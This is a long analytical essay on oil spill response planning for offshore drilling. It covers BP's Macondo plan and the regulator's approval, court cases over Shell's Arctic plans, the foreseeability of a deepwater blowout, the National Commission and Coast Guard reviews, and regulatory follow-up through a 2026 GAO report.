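In June 2010 the Gulf Restoration Network and the Sierra Club sued over the approval of BP's regional plan, calling the approval "arbitrary and capricious," the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision, Courthouse News reported. Their best evidence came from MMS's own website. The agency had written there that because skimmers can reach only a fraction of a scattered slick, recovery at sea was "at best only 10-15 percent of the spilled oil and often considerably less." It had nonetheless approved BP's skimming figure of nearly twice the daily discharge. The plaintiffs also alleged that MMS knew dispersants were about 33 percent effective when it accepted BP's assumption of 90 percent.

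MMS's plan reviewers used a measure that ignored its own researchers' explanation of why skimmers fail. MMS could answer that BP's skimming figure was an equipment rating required by the rules and not a forecast. That may be a good legal defence, but in making it the agency would concede that its reviewers had not applied the research.

The courts examined the law more closely in an Alaska case. In early 2012 BSEE, which had taken over from MMS, approved two Shell response plans for exploratory drilling in the Beaufort and Chukchi seas. Ten conservation groups sued that July. According to *Arctic drilling* (Murphy, 2012), they argued that BSEE had taken Shell's word for what it could do, and that Shell had not planned for a late-season spill that continued under the winter ice. Shell had tested its capping stack off Washington state, not in the Arctic. The last exercises with skimmers and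 boom in broken ice off Alaska, in 2000, had largely failed.

Shell replied that its response fleet was "second to none in the world" and that it could contain most of the oil near the rig. It had more in place than BP had at Macondo, including vessels that would stay close to the drilling. Expecting conservation groups to challenge the approvals, Shell had sued them first, asking a court to declare the approvals lawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that tactic in 2014.

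The groups lost their own case in the district court in 2013 and lost again, two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit on 11 June 2015 (*Alaska Wilderness League v. Jewell*). They had argued that Shell's plans assumed an unrealistically high rate of oil recovery at sea. The majority treated the disputed figure as an assumption used to decide how much equipment to provide, not as a forecast of how much oil Shell would recover.

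The larger dispute was over whether BSEE had discretion in approving the plans. The groups said it should first have consulted the government's wildlife agencies under the Endangered Species Act and prepared an environmental impact statement. Both duties depend on the agency having some discretion, because studying other effects cannot change the result if the agency must approve any plan that meets certain conditions.

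The Oil Pollution Act has six requirements for a response plan. It must:

- be consistent with the government's own contingency plans,
- name a person with full authority to act,
- identify the people and equipment needed to remove a worst-case discharge to the maximum extent practicable, and ensure their availability,
- describe training, equipment tests and drills,
- be updated periodically,
- go back to the agency for approval after any significant change.

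BSEE argued that it had to approve a plan that met these requirements and could not add environmental conditions of its own. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, found the law ambiguous and deferred to the agency's reading. BSEE therefore did not have to consult the wildlife agencies or prepare an impact statement.

Judge Dorothy Nelson dissented, arguing that BSEE used judgment in deciding whether a plan met the requirements, so approval was discretionary and the agency should have consulted. The third requirement supports her view, because someone has to decide what is practicable in broken ice, or with oil spread over hundreds of square miles, and can't do so by counting the items in a plan.

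The majority's reasoning is also weaker today because the Supreme Court told judges in June 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, although it left in place earlier rulings that had done so. A court considering the question for the first time would have to decide for itself how much freedom the Act gives BSEE.

Even under the majority's reading, MMS had to approve BP's plan only if it met the requirements, and the agency first had to decide whether it did. Congress required enough equipment to remove a worst-case discharge as far as practicable, but regulators let operators prove this with pump ratings, and MMS asked for only a brief description of how they would stop the flow. The Act also required the government to order changes to any plan that fell short, so MMS could have sent BP's back.

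## Whether a deepwater blowout had been foreseen

Soon after the explosion, BP spokesman David Nicholas called the accident "clearly unprecedented" and said the company had never experienced a blowout at that depth, according to The Day's *BP didn't plan for big spill*. Officials said similar things. Thad Allen, the US Coast Guard admiral who led the federal response, wrote in an October 2010 report for the service that government and industry had "underestimated the significant risks of a well blowout a mile below the surface." If nobody could have expected the accident, BP and MMS had a good excuse for a plan with no method of stopping it.

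BP could not literally claim that a blowout at Macondo was unforeseeable, because the law told operators to plan for the largest "foreseeable" discharge and BP had calculated one for a blowout there. The excuse could hold only in a narrower form, that such a blowout was so far from anyone's experience that a sensible company would calculate the discharge and do nothing more. That claim depends on four premises: no comparable blowout had happened, experts had not warned of one, nobody had rehearsed one in an exercise, and the industry's record made one very unlikely.

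### Ixtoc I

The closest precedent was Ixtoc I, a 1979 blowout in the Mexican part of the Gulf after which skimmers recovered little of the oil. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, was drilling the well in about 164 feet of water. According to NOAA's *IXTOC I; Bahia de Campeche, Mexico*, the well lost circulation of drilling mud on 3 June and blew out. The oil and gas caught fire, and the burning platform collapsed over the wellhead.

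The blowout preventer failed twice. When the crew first closed it, its blades could not cut the drill collars, the thick pipe that weights the bottom of the drill string. Divers later got through wreckage that included 3,000 metres of drill pipe and closed the preventer, but the pressure began to rupture its valves and they had to reopen it. Pemex also pumped metal balls into the well. Most of the first ones came back out, but a later batch of 108,000 reportedly cut the flow from 20,000 to 10,000 barrels a day, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Crews finally sealed Ixtoc in March 1980 by drilling two relief wells and pumping mud, water and cement through them. The blowout had lasted 295 days, according to *Ixtoc 1* by Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution.

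Nobody measured how much oil escaped from Ixtoc. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution estimates 126 million gallons, or 3 million barrels. Cedre gives a range of 470,000 to 1.5 million tonnes, roughly 3.4 to 11 million barrels, and says a third to a half of it burned. The top of that range is hard to believe because it implies an average of 37,000 barrels a day, and NOAA puts the flow at 10,000 to 30,000. Ixtoc lasted more than three times as long as Macondo but, on the lower figures, released somewhat less oil. Allen's report calls the 2010 spill "unprecedented in both scope and duration," which is true of US waters but not of the Gulf as a whole.

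The main difference between Ixtoc I and Macondo was that Macondo was in water about 30 times as deep, and no company had yet lost control of a well for long in deep water. But this only partly supports the defence. Pemex could send divers to the wellhead and still needed more than nine months, so an operator working beyond the reach of divers had little reason to expect an easier job. Equipment had improved since 1979, and BP stopped its well in less than a third of the time, but it used a capping stack that engineers had to prepare during the spill.

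Until August 2009, someone reading the record could still have treated Ixtoc as an exception. Cedre mentions three earlier offshore blowouts, in California, Iran and Norway, and says crews stopped each within ten days. On 21 August 2009, a month after MMS approved BP's regional plan, a well blew out at the West Atlas rig off Australia and flowed for more than ten weeks.

### Warnings about blowout preventers

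MMS had commissioned three studies that cast doubt on the blowout preventers everyone was relying on. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reviews them.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, advised in 2001 that every blowout preventer used in deep water should have two blind shear rams, each a pair of blades that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. Most of these rams can cut the body of the pipe but not the thicker joints between sections, so a preventer with only one ram, like the Deepwater Horizon's, can fail to seal the well if a joint is between the blades.

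West Engineering Services, a consultancy, looked at 14 cases in 2002 and found that only seven included a test of whether the blowout preventer could cut the pipe. Five of the seven passed in the workshop. When West allowed for the higher pressures of actual drilling, three of six passed, which it called "a grim picture of the probability of success." West reported in 2004 that only half the operators taking delivery of a new rig had asked for a cutting test. It also cited Ixtoc as a case in which a preventer had failed to cut and seal.

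Six preventers are too few to give a failure rate for the industry. West's tests were also easier than the real task in one respect, because they covered cutting the pipe but not sealing a well with oil and gas rushing through it. The engineers were assessing a machine, not forecasting a spill. Still, the studies were specific, and they went to MMS, the agency that approved the plans. They gave it an obvious reason to ask what an operator would do if the preventer failed. Two years after the last study, MMS issued guidance that asked operators to "briefly describe" source control.

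Before the cement failed at Macondo, MMS had studied the causes of earlier blowouts. The Day reports that a 2007 agency study examined 39 blowouts in the Gulf between 1992 and 2006 and found that cementing had contributed to 18.

Research on deepwater spills had been under way for a decade. In the DeepSpill experiment of June 2000, researchers released oil and gas more than 800 metres down off Norway and tracked them as they rose. They wanted data for computer models of where the oil would go, so the work offered no help with closing a well. MMS and a group of oil companies paid for the experiment, so they must have considered a deepwater spill possible.

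### NOAA's comments on the leasing plan

Critics have often cited a warning from NOAA, the government's ocean science agency. On 21 September 2009, NOAA sent MMS comments on a draft plan for offshore leasing from 2010 to 2015. PEER's *NOAA Raises Red Flags on Aggressive Offshore Drilling Plan* made the comments public. NOAA objected that MMS had used spill statistics ending in 2004, which left out the damage from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. In extracts that Common Dreams (2010) published, NOAA called the analysis of spill risks "understated and generally not supported or referenced." It also challenged the draft's statement that accidental spills should not substantially reduce fish stocks.

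The National Commission released its report in January 2011 with a multimedia presentation that opened with the line "Nobody considered it possible." A reader wrote to the environmental group SkyTruth to point out that NOAA's scientists had clearly considered it possible, and the group published the letter in *National Oil Spill Commission Releases Final Report*.

NOAA's comments are weak evidence that a deepwater blowout had been foreseen. Its criticism of spill response was largely about the Arctic, where it wanted no drilling until companies could respond better, and Petroleum News quotes it on the difficulty of recovering oil from ice. Its Gulf examples were rigs and pipelines that hurricanes had damaged. The comments also came after MMS had approved both of BP's plans.

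The two sides also disagree about how MMS's parent department responded. PEER's *NOAA Concerns Brushed Aside in Obama Offshore Drilling Plan* accused the administration of ignoring the advice in the drilling strategy it announced three weeks before the blowout. In HuffPost's *NOAA Warned Interior It Was Underestimating Threat Of Serious Spill*, a NOAA spokesman said the agency's critical concerns had been met, since the strategy halted new Arctic leases. Both accounts could be right, but neither has much to do with deep wells in the Gulf.

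### What the exercises rehearsed

The U.S. Coast Guard held six national exercises for very large spills between 1997 and March 2010, according to its *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011). The one that came closest to Macondo took place in New Orleans in April 2002. *Lessons Learned from 2002 Spill of National Significance (SONS) Exercise* (Zukowski, Brolin and colleagues, 2003) describes almost two years of preparation by a group that included ExxonMobil. SCAA (2002), the spill contractors' trade association, told its members that the Marine Spill Response Corporation, on which BP's plan would later depend, also took part. The organisers revised the format after the attacks of September 2001, and participants talked through their decisions around a table.

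The Christian Science Monitor's *Offshore drilling disaster* describes a scenario in which an ExxonMobil platform explodes about ten miles off Louisiana, near a bay where the water in places averages four feet deep. The explosion releases up to 3,000 barrels of oil, and the discharge takes 30 days to control. If 3,000 barrels was a daily rate, the spill would have totaled up to 90,000 barrels, about 2 percent of what Macondo released.

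Although this accident was modest, the follow-up report found too little dispersant, too few aircraft to spray it, limited understanding of how to burn oil at sea, and federal rules that held back research. It was also unclear how to get help from the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) quotes the report as concluding that companies would not adequately develop new response technology unless the government required them to use it.

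Allen played the national commander in that exercise and held the post eight years later during the Macondo response. He said a "significant stockpile" of dispersant had helped in the first days. Another gap, identified in the 2002 report, was that nobody knew what the national commander was supposed to do. The Coast Guard defined the role only in the year before the March 2010 exercise. One of its planners, Lieutenant Kelly Dietrich, credited that work with a smooth start to the real response.

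The recommendation on technology led to no change, and seven years later BP's plan still listed no equipment for closing a well on the seabed. The Coast Guard's own review found that the service "repeated past mistakes" at Macondo and had no formal process for consulting old lessons during a response.

Later exercises did not involve wells. The 2004 scenario was a tanker explosion off Long Beach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ports Undertake Largest Oil Spill Exercise in U.S. History*, and the 2007 scenario was an earthquake that broke open fuel tanks along the Mississippi. On 24 and 25 March 2010, less than four weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, officials in New England rehearsed a collision off Maine in which a tanker lost 18 million gallons, or about 430,000 barrels, an amount Macondo released in a week. Because a tanker holds a limited amount of oil, officials could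 not practice sustaining a response while a well kept flowing.

MMS ran its own unannounced drills for operators from 1989. Maritime Professional's *BOEMRE Holds Unannounced Spill Drill* describes them as tests of whether a company could notify the right people, make timely decisions and respond properly. After Macondo, regulators tested one operator's response to a simulated deepwater blowout, and BSEE later held the first full-scale deployment of equipment for closing a deep well.

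Nobody had rehearsed a spill like Macondo, but that is a weak excuse because the government and the companies picked the scenarios themselves. They kept choosing spills in shallow water or from ships while MMS approved wells in water a mile deep.

### The safety record

The best argument for BP and MMS is that companies had drilled thousands of wells in the Gulf's federal waters without a blowout causing a very large spill. Before 2010, the largest spill from a drilling accident in US waters was the Santa Barbara blowout of 1969, which released about 80,000 barrels. None of the 39 Gulf blowouts that MMS studied released nearly that much. A prediction in 2009 that a particular well would release millions of barrels would almost certainly have been wrong.

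Even a long record without a catastrophic blowout can leave room for a substantial risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies had drilled 3,000 deepwater wells without one. If the true chance were one in 1,000 per well, a record this clean would still occur about 5 percent of the time. The record therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which at 100 new wells a year would mean a catastrophe every ten years on average. The real risk may have been far lower. The calculation also assumes that future wells resemble past ones, but companies were drilling deeper.

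The Coast Guard's review found that successful prevention had left fewer of its people with experience of a large spill and had encouraged the belief that the job needed fewer resources. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the National Commission's co-chairs, who wrote that the industry's business culture "succumbed to a false sense of security."

MMS received reports on many hazards, including hurricanes, pipelines and ice, and most of the accidents they described did not happen. With hindsight, it is easy to pick out the two or three reports that fit a blowout. A fairer test is what a careful official could have concluded in early 2009 without knowing which well would fail. NOAA's comments do not count under this test, since they came later and mostly concerned something else. The official could have learned about dispersant shortages from the 2002 exercise, but little about deep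 wells. Ixtoc and the preventer studies are much stronger evidence, because they showed that a blowout preventer could fail and that a well might then flow for months.

BP's plan had to say what the company would do if an accident happened, not predict one, so the objection that critics are judging it in hindsight is weaker than usual. BP promised to assemble experts if it could not control the source, which suggests that someone had considered that the blowout preventer might fail but had not worked out what to do next.

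### Which parts of the accident the plan covered

"Unforeseen" runs together several things that BP's filings treated very differently.

| Part of the accident | Precedent before April 2010 | What BP's filings contained |
|---|---|---|
| An exploratory well blows out and keeps flowing | Ixtoc I | A worst-case discharge for exploratory wells |
| It releases tens of thousands of barrels a day | Ixtoc I, at up to 30,000 | Daily figures of 162,000 and 250,000 barrels |
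| The wellhead is 5,000 feet down | None of comparable length | The water depth, but no method for closing a well there |
| The flow lasts about three months | Ixtoc I, at 295 days | No estimate of duration or total volume |
| The first attempts to stop it fail | Ixtoc I | A promise to assemble experts |

BP had planned for a blowout, and for a higher flow rate than actually occurred, but not for one that lasted as long. The regulator was partly responsible because its rules required planning for 30 days, the same period used in the 2002 exercise. Yet BP's own drilling schedule showed that a relief well could take much longer.

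After the blowout preventer failed, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak on 6 May to funnel the oil up to a ship. Engineers knew that methane meeting cold seawater could form hydrates, an icy slush, and clog the dome. *Containment Dome*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, lists this as the chief worry beforehand. Hydrates did clog the dome, and they also made it float. BP then tried a "top kill," pumping heavy mud into the top of the well to force the oil back down. This works only if the mud goes in faster than the flow can carry it out, and Legal Planet reports that the lack of a proper flow estimate may have caused the attempt to fail.

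Although nobody in 2009 could have listed those failures in order, BP could have assumed that some attempts would fail and worked out beforehand how each method depended on the flow rate, what might block it and which equipment should be ready next. Pemex had gone through much the same sequence in 1979, first trying the blowout preventer, then pumping material in from above, and finally waiting for relief wells.

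## The National Commission's findings and what became of them

The fullest official judgement of the plans came from the National Commission, also called the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama announced on 22 May 2010 while the well was still flowing. Its seven members had six months to determine the causes of the disaster, improve the country's ability to respond to spills and recommend reforms. The co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, and William Reilly, a Republican who had run the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

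The Commission had no subpoena power, so its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had to rely on persuasion to obtain testimony and documents. When the Commission's *Final Report* came out on 11 January 2011, investigators were still examining the blowout preventer, and the rig lay out of reach on the seabed. These limits matter less for the findings on planning, because the government already held the response plans and much of the clean-up had taken place in public view.

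### What the Commission found in the plans

The Commission concluded that neither BP nor the federal government was ready for a spill of this size and complexity. It cited the references to walruses and a dead wildlife expert in BP's plan, but it objected mainly to the skimming capacity the plan claimed. IADC's *BP's Role*, a short version of the Commission's account, describes the contractors as "quickly outmatched." The Commission found the other four companies' plans almost identical to BP's and their claims just as unrealistic.

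The Oil Spill Commission criticized the Minerals Management Service (MMS) mostly for how few people saw the plans. According to the Commission, MMS did not send them to any other federal agency for comment as part of its review. It passed only a few of the Gulf plans to its own environmental staff or to outside experts such as NOAA. The public could not comment on a plan before approval or read it afterwards. Other agencies also relied on MMS's analysis of spill risks in their own environmental reviews, so any mistakes in it carried over into those reviews.

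The Commission was equally critical of clean-up technology. Twenty-one years after the Exxon Valdez spill, crews were still using boom, skimmers and dispersants, "to limited effect." Congress had never appropriated even half of the research money the Oil Pollution Act authorised. The large oil companies had spent very little on such research, and the spill removal organisations had little to spend.

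Some in the industry replied that more research would have made no difference, because no technology will ever collect more than a fraction of the oil in a large spill. The Commission called this speculative, since nobody had made a serious investment. It pointed out that several promising techniques, including beach-cleaning machines and equipment for injecting dispersant at the wellhead, appeared within months once people started working on them. The industry may be partly right about skimmers, because the thin, scattered oil that kept them from working well at Macondo would also limit better ones, but that may still be a poor reason to have neglected everything else.

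### Inventing the equipment during the spill

The Commission found that, apart from closing the blowout preventer, nobody had a proven way to stop a deepwater blowout quickly. According to Commission staff quoted by Legal Planet, the government was just as unprepared to supervise efforts to stop one.

BP's actions over the following months support this. Within a week of the explosion it was adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new devices. *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011), a report by petroleum engineers at Louisiana State University for the Commission's staff, examines the four main attempts in order: the containment dome, the top kill, the capping stack and the static kill. The dome clogged with hydrates in May, and the top kill failed at the end of that month. In early June crews cut away the broken riser and fitted a loose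 cap, known as the top hat, which piped some of the oil to a ship. The flow stopped only on 15 July, when crews closed the capping stack.

In both the top kill and the static kill, crews pumped heavy mud into the top of the well. During the top kill in May, the rushing oil carried the mud away. By the static kill in August, a set of valves called the capping stack had closed the well, so the mud stayed in and its weight held the oil down. BP could have worked out before any accident that it would need a capping stack ready to close the well before pumping in mud.

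Crews also had little information about the state of the well. The Oil Spill Commission reported that the blowout preventer had a single pressure gauge, accurate only to within 400 pounds per square inch, and nothing to show whether its rams had closed. BP and the government had to take gamma-ray images of the preventer on the seabed to find out.

BP's well design also complicated the decision to close the well. One string of casing contained rupture disks, which are meant to burst before trapped pressure can crush or split the pipe. If they had burst, closing the well at the top might have forced oil out through the side and into the surrounding rock. BP had not considered this risk when it designed the well.

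Like the engineering, the supervision was improvised. According to Snow, MMS and Coast Guard officials in Houston drafted a process for identifying hazards in each operation. The MMS regional director or his deputy in Louisiana then reviewed BP's procedures again. Government oversight became substantial only after the Secretary of Energy's science team, the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined in. From then on, according to the Commission, BP had to justify its choices and consider what might go wrong.

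The Commission rightly gave BP some credit for the speed of the work, but the delay added greatly to the spill. The well released an average of about 58,000 barrels a day, so capping it one day earlier would have kept as much oil out of the Gulf as the skimmers collected in roughly five weeks. A stack built in advance would have saved the time spent designing and assembling one, though not the whole 84 days, since crews would still have had to clear the wreckage and settle the question of the rupture disks.

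### The Coast Guard's own review

The U.S. Coast Guard published its own assessment, the *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), the same month. The Coast Guard's commandant had ordered the review in June 2010 to improve preparedness, not to assign blame. A team of federal and state officials carried it out, with advisers from the oil industry, the spill contractors and a conservation group. Commission staff sat in on the review's interviews, so the two reports are not fully independent where they agree.

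The Coast Guard's team concluded that BP's approved plan met government standards. It wrote that, on paper, the arrangements should have been "adequate to prevent any significant environmental damage." Yet the spill overwhelmed BP's contractors and the extra equipment that arrived from around the country and abroad.

The team judged BP's compliance generously, since BP's plan fell short of MMS's requirements on staffing and storage. But if the team was even roughly right, its finding reflects worse on the regulator than cheating by BP would have, because an honest company following the same rules would have been no better prepared.

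The two reports seem to contradict each other on equipment. The Oil Spill Commission wrote that the capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist." The U.S. Coast Guard found that the skimming capacity at the scene, calculated by the federal formula, exceeded what the plan required. The Coast Guard is right about the skimmers, which were there in large numbers. The Commission's statement makes sense only if "capacity" means the amount of oil the skimmers could actually recover. The Coast Guard's team also notes that a five-mile safety zone around the crowded well site kept skimmers away from some of the thickest oil.

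The reports agree on source control. The response-plan rules did not require plans for capturing oil under water or drilling relief wells. Yet the devices that BP built and fitted during the spill captured roughly twice as much oil as skimming and burning combined, making them the most effective part of the response.

The Coast Guard's team also criticised its own service. Under a 2007 agreement the Coast Guard could comment on any offshore response plan, but it had not commented on BP's, and the team found evidence that the Coast Guard had not reviewed any in the Gulf in recent years. Many of the officers interviewed, including some in senior posts during the spill, had never seen BP's plan. The team thought the Coast Guard's pollution work had severely declined over the previous decade, possibly because attention and money had shifted to homeland security.

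The government's plans had some of the same faults as BP's. Committees led by the Coast Guard write an area contingency plan for each stretch of coast, and several of the Gulf plans still had sections marked "To Be Developed." The worst case in the plan for south-eastern Louisiana was a million-barrel spill from a tanker hitting an offshore structure. The plan also included a blowout, but of only 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, far below the figures in many oil companies' plans for the same waters. The New Orleans committee was supposed to meet every year but had met seven times in ten years. Its minutes mention no schedule for testing the equipment listed in the plan.

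The Coast Guard's team judged the management of the response more favorably than the Commission did. It praised the command structure and found that BP and Coast Guard staff had worked well together. The Commission thought that the public had reasonably expected the government to be in charge, but that the government at first lacked both the expertise and the capacity to oversee work on the well.

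### Whether one accident could condemn an industry

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, objected that the Commission had judged a whole industry by a single accident. The Commission had written that the mistakes of BP, Halliburton and Transocean were so systematic that they "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry." One blowout is weak evidence for that claim, even though Halliburton and Transocean also worked for other oil companies. Thousands of wells in the Gulf had not blown out, and the Commission had not studied how other operators ran their rigs in nearly as much detail as it studied Macondo.

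The objection is much weaker against the findings on planning, which did not depend on how BP had drilled its well. Five companies had filed plans with the same weaknesses, and the head of ExxonMobil had told Congress that the industry was not well equipped for large spills. When BP asked other companies for help, they sent experts and equipment, but none had a capping system ready for a deepwater well. Even a careful operator would therefore have been no better prepared when a blowout began.

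The Coast Guard's review, whose advisers included an American Petroleum Institute representative, found the same gap in the rules. The representative's involvement makes it harder to dismiss the finding as uninformed about the industry, but it does not prove that the institute agreed, because the review presents only its own team's views.

The Commission wanted companies to police one another as well as submit to a stronger regulator. In the chapter *Safety is not proprietary*, it wrote that the industry would have to transform its safety culture to "earn the privilege of access" to oil on federal property.

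### What the Commission recommended

The Oil Spill Commission made ten recommendations on spill response and well containment.

| Subject | Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Interior Department | Create a rigorous and open process for analysing spill risks and planning the response |
| Response | EPA and Coast Guard | Write distinct plans and procedures for a Spill of National Significance |
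| Response | EPA and Coast Guard | Involve state and local officials more in planning and training, and create a local body like the citizens' councils in Alaska |
| Response | Congress | Guarantee money for research on spill response and encourage private research |
| Response | EPA | Update its dispersant tests, and make advance approval depend on how long, how far and how much oil a spill releases |
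| Response | Coast Guard | Issue guidance that it will not generally authorise offshore sand barriers against oil |
| Containment | National Response Team, a group of federal agencies | Build and keep the expertise to oversee source control |
| Containment | Interior Department | Require detailed source-control plans in response plans and in applications for permits to drill |
| Containment | National Response Team | Build and keep the expertise to estimate a well's flow early |
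| Containment | Interior Department | Require wells to have accurate sensors and a design that reduces the risk of damage when crews try to contain a blowout |

The advice on sand barriers came from an expensive failure. Louisiana's leaders had pressed for a chain of them offshore, and federal officials agreed mainly because of that pressure. Contractors had built about 6 percent of the project by the time BP capped the well. Estimates of the oil the barriers trapped do not go much above 1,000 barrels, which is less than the well released in half an hour.

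The Commission broke its first recommendation into steps. It told the Interior Department to:

- revise its rules and guidance on response plans in light of the spill,
- set up a new review process that covers all critical scenarios, including containment, and verifies that operators can do what their plans describe,
- employ reviewers with enough technical expertise,
- have the Coast Guard, EPA and NOAA review and approve the plans too, take public comments before approval and publish the plans afterwards,
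- use the companies' worst-case figures in its environmental reviews.

For source control, the Commission wanted operators to show in each response plan that their containment technology was "immediately deployable and effective," and in each application for a permit to drill that the equipment would fit the specific well. Here too, other agencies with relevant expertise were to review and approve the plans.

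The Commission also recommended something close to the "safety case" used in the North Sea, where the operator must assess the dangers of a specific operation and show the regulator how it will control them. It proposed starting with wells in more than 5,000 feet of water, areas of complex geology and frontier regions such as the Arctic. BP had given the water depth at Macondo as 4,992 feet, so the depth threshold alone would not have covered it.

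The Coast Guard's review recommended, as the Commission's list did not, that companies plan their clean-up to last as long as a relief well would take, or until something else stopped the flow. Crews sealed Macondo on 19 September, 152 days after the explosion, about five times the 30 days in the rules.

Progress on these recommendations was slow. Schrope (2012), in *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts*, reported that the former commissioners kept checking progress after the Commission formally disbanded. Two years after the blowout, they gave the Obama administration a B, industry a C+ and Congress a D, and said that many underlying problems remained.

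### Containment equipment on call

Industry and the regulator moved fastest on source control, partly because companies could not resume drilling without it. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a joint $1 billion system for containing deepwater blowouts, to be run by a new non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company. A second group formed around Helix, a contractor whose vessels had been used at Macondo.

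A capping stack shuts off a well at the seabed after the blowout preventer has failed to do so. Crews lower it onto the top of the well with its valves open, so that the oil flows through it instead of pushing it away. They lock it in place, then close the valves one at a time while watching the pressure. If the well looks too weak to be closed, they can leave some valves open and pipe the oil up to ships.

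In November 2010 the regulator issued notice to lessees 2010-N10, which applied mainly to drilling from floating rigs. Operators had to sign a statement that they would follow the regulations. The regulator would also assess whether each operator had shown that it could get and use containment equipment that was, in the words quoted by the Oil Spill Commission, "adequate to promptly respond to a blowout or other loss of well control." The notice listed equipment including capping stacks, containment domes, remotely operated vehicles and ships to collect the oil.

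The requirement immediately delayed drilling approvals. The government lifted its ban on deepwater drilling in October 2010, but it did not approve any well of the kind the ban had stopped until the end of February 2011, when Noble Energy could rely on the Helix equipment.

The Commission observed that a notice was quicker to issue but that a change to the regulations might last longer. In 2016 the Interior Department added requirements for containment equipment and regular testing of capping stacks to its well control regulations. This meets much of the Commission's recommendation, although the requirements are in the drilling rules rather than the rules for response plans.

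The Marine Well Containment Company's first system could collect up to 60,000 barrels a day, about the peak flow at Macondo, and a later one up to 100,000. BP's worst-case figure for its Mississippi Canyon well was 250,000 barrels a day. If a well that large were too damaged to close, more than half of its oil would escape even with the bigger system working perfectly. Collecting capacity would hardly matter if crews could close the well, which is why the well's strength is so important. The Commission's advice on sensors and well design was aimed at this problem, but it gets less attention than the capping stacks.

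### Splitting the regulator and joining it again

Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar began to break up MMS while the oil was still flowing. He renamed it the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement and announced that its work would be split among three offices. Revenue collection moved to its own office in October 2010. A year later the rest became two agencies, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety and spill preparedness.

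The Oil Spill Commission called the plan a significant improvement but thought it did not go far enough. In its account, years of pressure from industry and from politicians who wanted lease revenue had led MMS to put quick development ahead of safety. The Commission thought separating the offices would not by itself protect the safety staff from that pressure, so it wanted an independent safety agency within the department, with its own enforcement power. Instead, the two new agencies answered to the same assistant secretary.

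The department has since replaced the separated agencies with a single Marine Minerals Administration. If the Commission was right about MMS, this brings back part of the old problem, because leasing and safety again share the same leadership. The case for the split was always stronger for safety enforcement than for response plans, because BSEE kept using MMS's skimming formula for as long as it was a separate agency.

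### The plan rules in 2026

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined spill preparedness again in November 2026. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that the 1997 rules for response plans were outdated and no longer matched how the industry works. GAO warned that this increased the risk that companies would be unprepared for a spill.

BSEE began trying to change them soon after its creation in 2011, and has since begun two rulemakings and issued more guidance. The latest proposal would have added the lessons of Deepwater Horizon, current guidance and the industry's best practices to the rules, but in May 2026 it was stalled within the Interior Department. The first step on the Commission's list for response plans was therefore unfinished more than fifteen years later.

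The rules treat stopping the oil and cleaning it up differently. A deepwater operator now has to show that it can get a capping stack, but the skimming formula and the 30-day limit have not changed. The Commission and the Coast Guard both asked for changes to the skimming formula. The Commission wanted to give contractors a reason to build better equipment.

The rules also still require offshore response plans to go to the Interior Department for approval. The Commission wanted the Coast Guard, EPA and NOAA to approve them too. The Coast Guard's review recommended only that reviewing the plans be mandatory, which would have been an easy improvement. An officer who had run a skimming operation might well have noticed that BP's plan had too little storage.

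### Readiness described and readiness demonstrated

BP's plan described its readiness in lists, contracts and ratings. The Commission told Interior to verify that operators could perform as their plans said. To demonstrate this, an operator has to carry out the task, or a realistic part of it, while someone else watches and can record a failure.

| Task | What describes readiness | What demonstrates it |
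|---|---|---|
| Assemble a response team | A list of names and positions | An exercise without warning, in which those people answer and make decisions |
| Skim oil | Pump ratings and the federal formula | Measured recovery in a test tank or at sea |
| Close a well on the seabed | A contract for a capping stack | Lowering the stack, locking it on and putting it under pressure |
| Keep going until a relief well is finished | A written 30-day scenario | Nothing short of a long spill, though exercises can test parts of it |

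BSEE can collect some of this evidence. Its Oil Spill Preparedness Division runs exercises and checks equipment to make sure operators keep the machinery and skills their plans rely on. Surprise exercises are especially useful because a company that knows the date can bring in its best people and repair the pumps beforehand.

According to GAO, BSEE met its annual target for "high-value, unannounced exercises" only once in seven years. The number of preparedness activities it carries out each year has also fallen since 2019. BSEE officials cited fewer response plans to oversee, different priorities and fewer staff. Having fewer plans could justify some of the decline, but it does not explain the missed targets, since BSEE had already lowered some of them and still fell short.

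The capping equipment has been better tested. In July 2012 BSEE ordered Shell to deploy the Marine Well Containment Company's stack in an exercise at a site in the Gulf almost 7,000 feet deep. Crews lowered the stack on wires, locked it on to a mock wellhead and raised the pressure inside to 10,000 pounds per square inch. The exercise showed that the stack was available and that crews could ship it and fit it at that depth, but with no oil flowing and no wreckage in the way. The best evidence that a stack can close a flowing deepwater well is still a single case, Macondo.

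Shell had federal approval for its Arctic response plans by early 2012, and its equipment included a dome for capturing oil from a blowout. That September the dome was badly damaged during a trial in the calm water of Puget Sound, near Seattle. Shell gave up drilling into oil-bearing rock that year and drilled only the upper parts of its wells. The trial revealed a fault that officials had not found when they reviewed the plans, and discovering it during a blowout in the Chukchi Sea would have been much worse.

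In 2016 the Interior Department wrote special rules for exploratory drilling from mobile rigs in the Arctic, where help is far away and ice can end the season early. Operators had to keep a capping stack within 24 hours of the well and a containment dome within seven days of it. They also needed a second rig that could drill a relief well and plug the blowout within 45 days, because the Chukchi Sea, unlike the Gulf, may have no other rigs working nearby.

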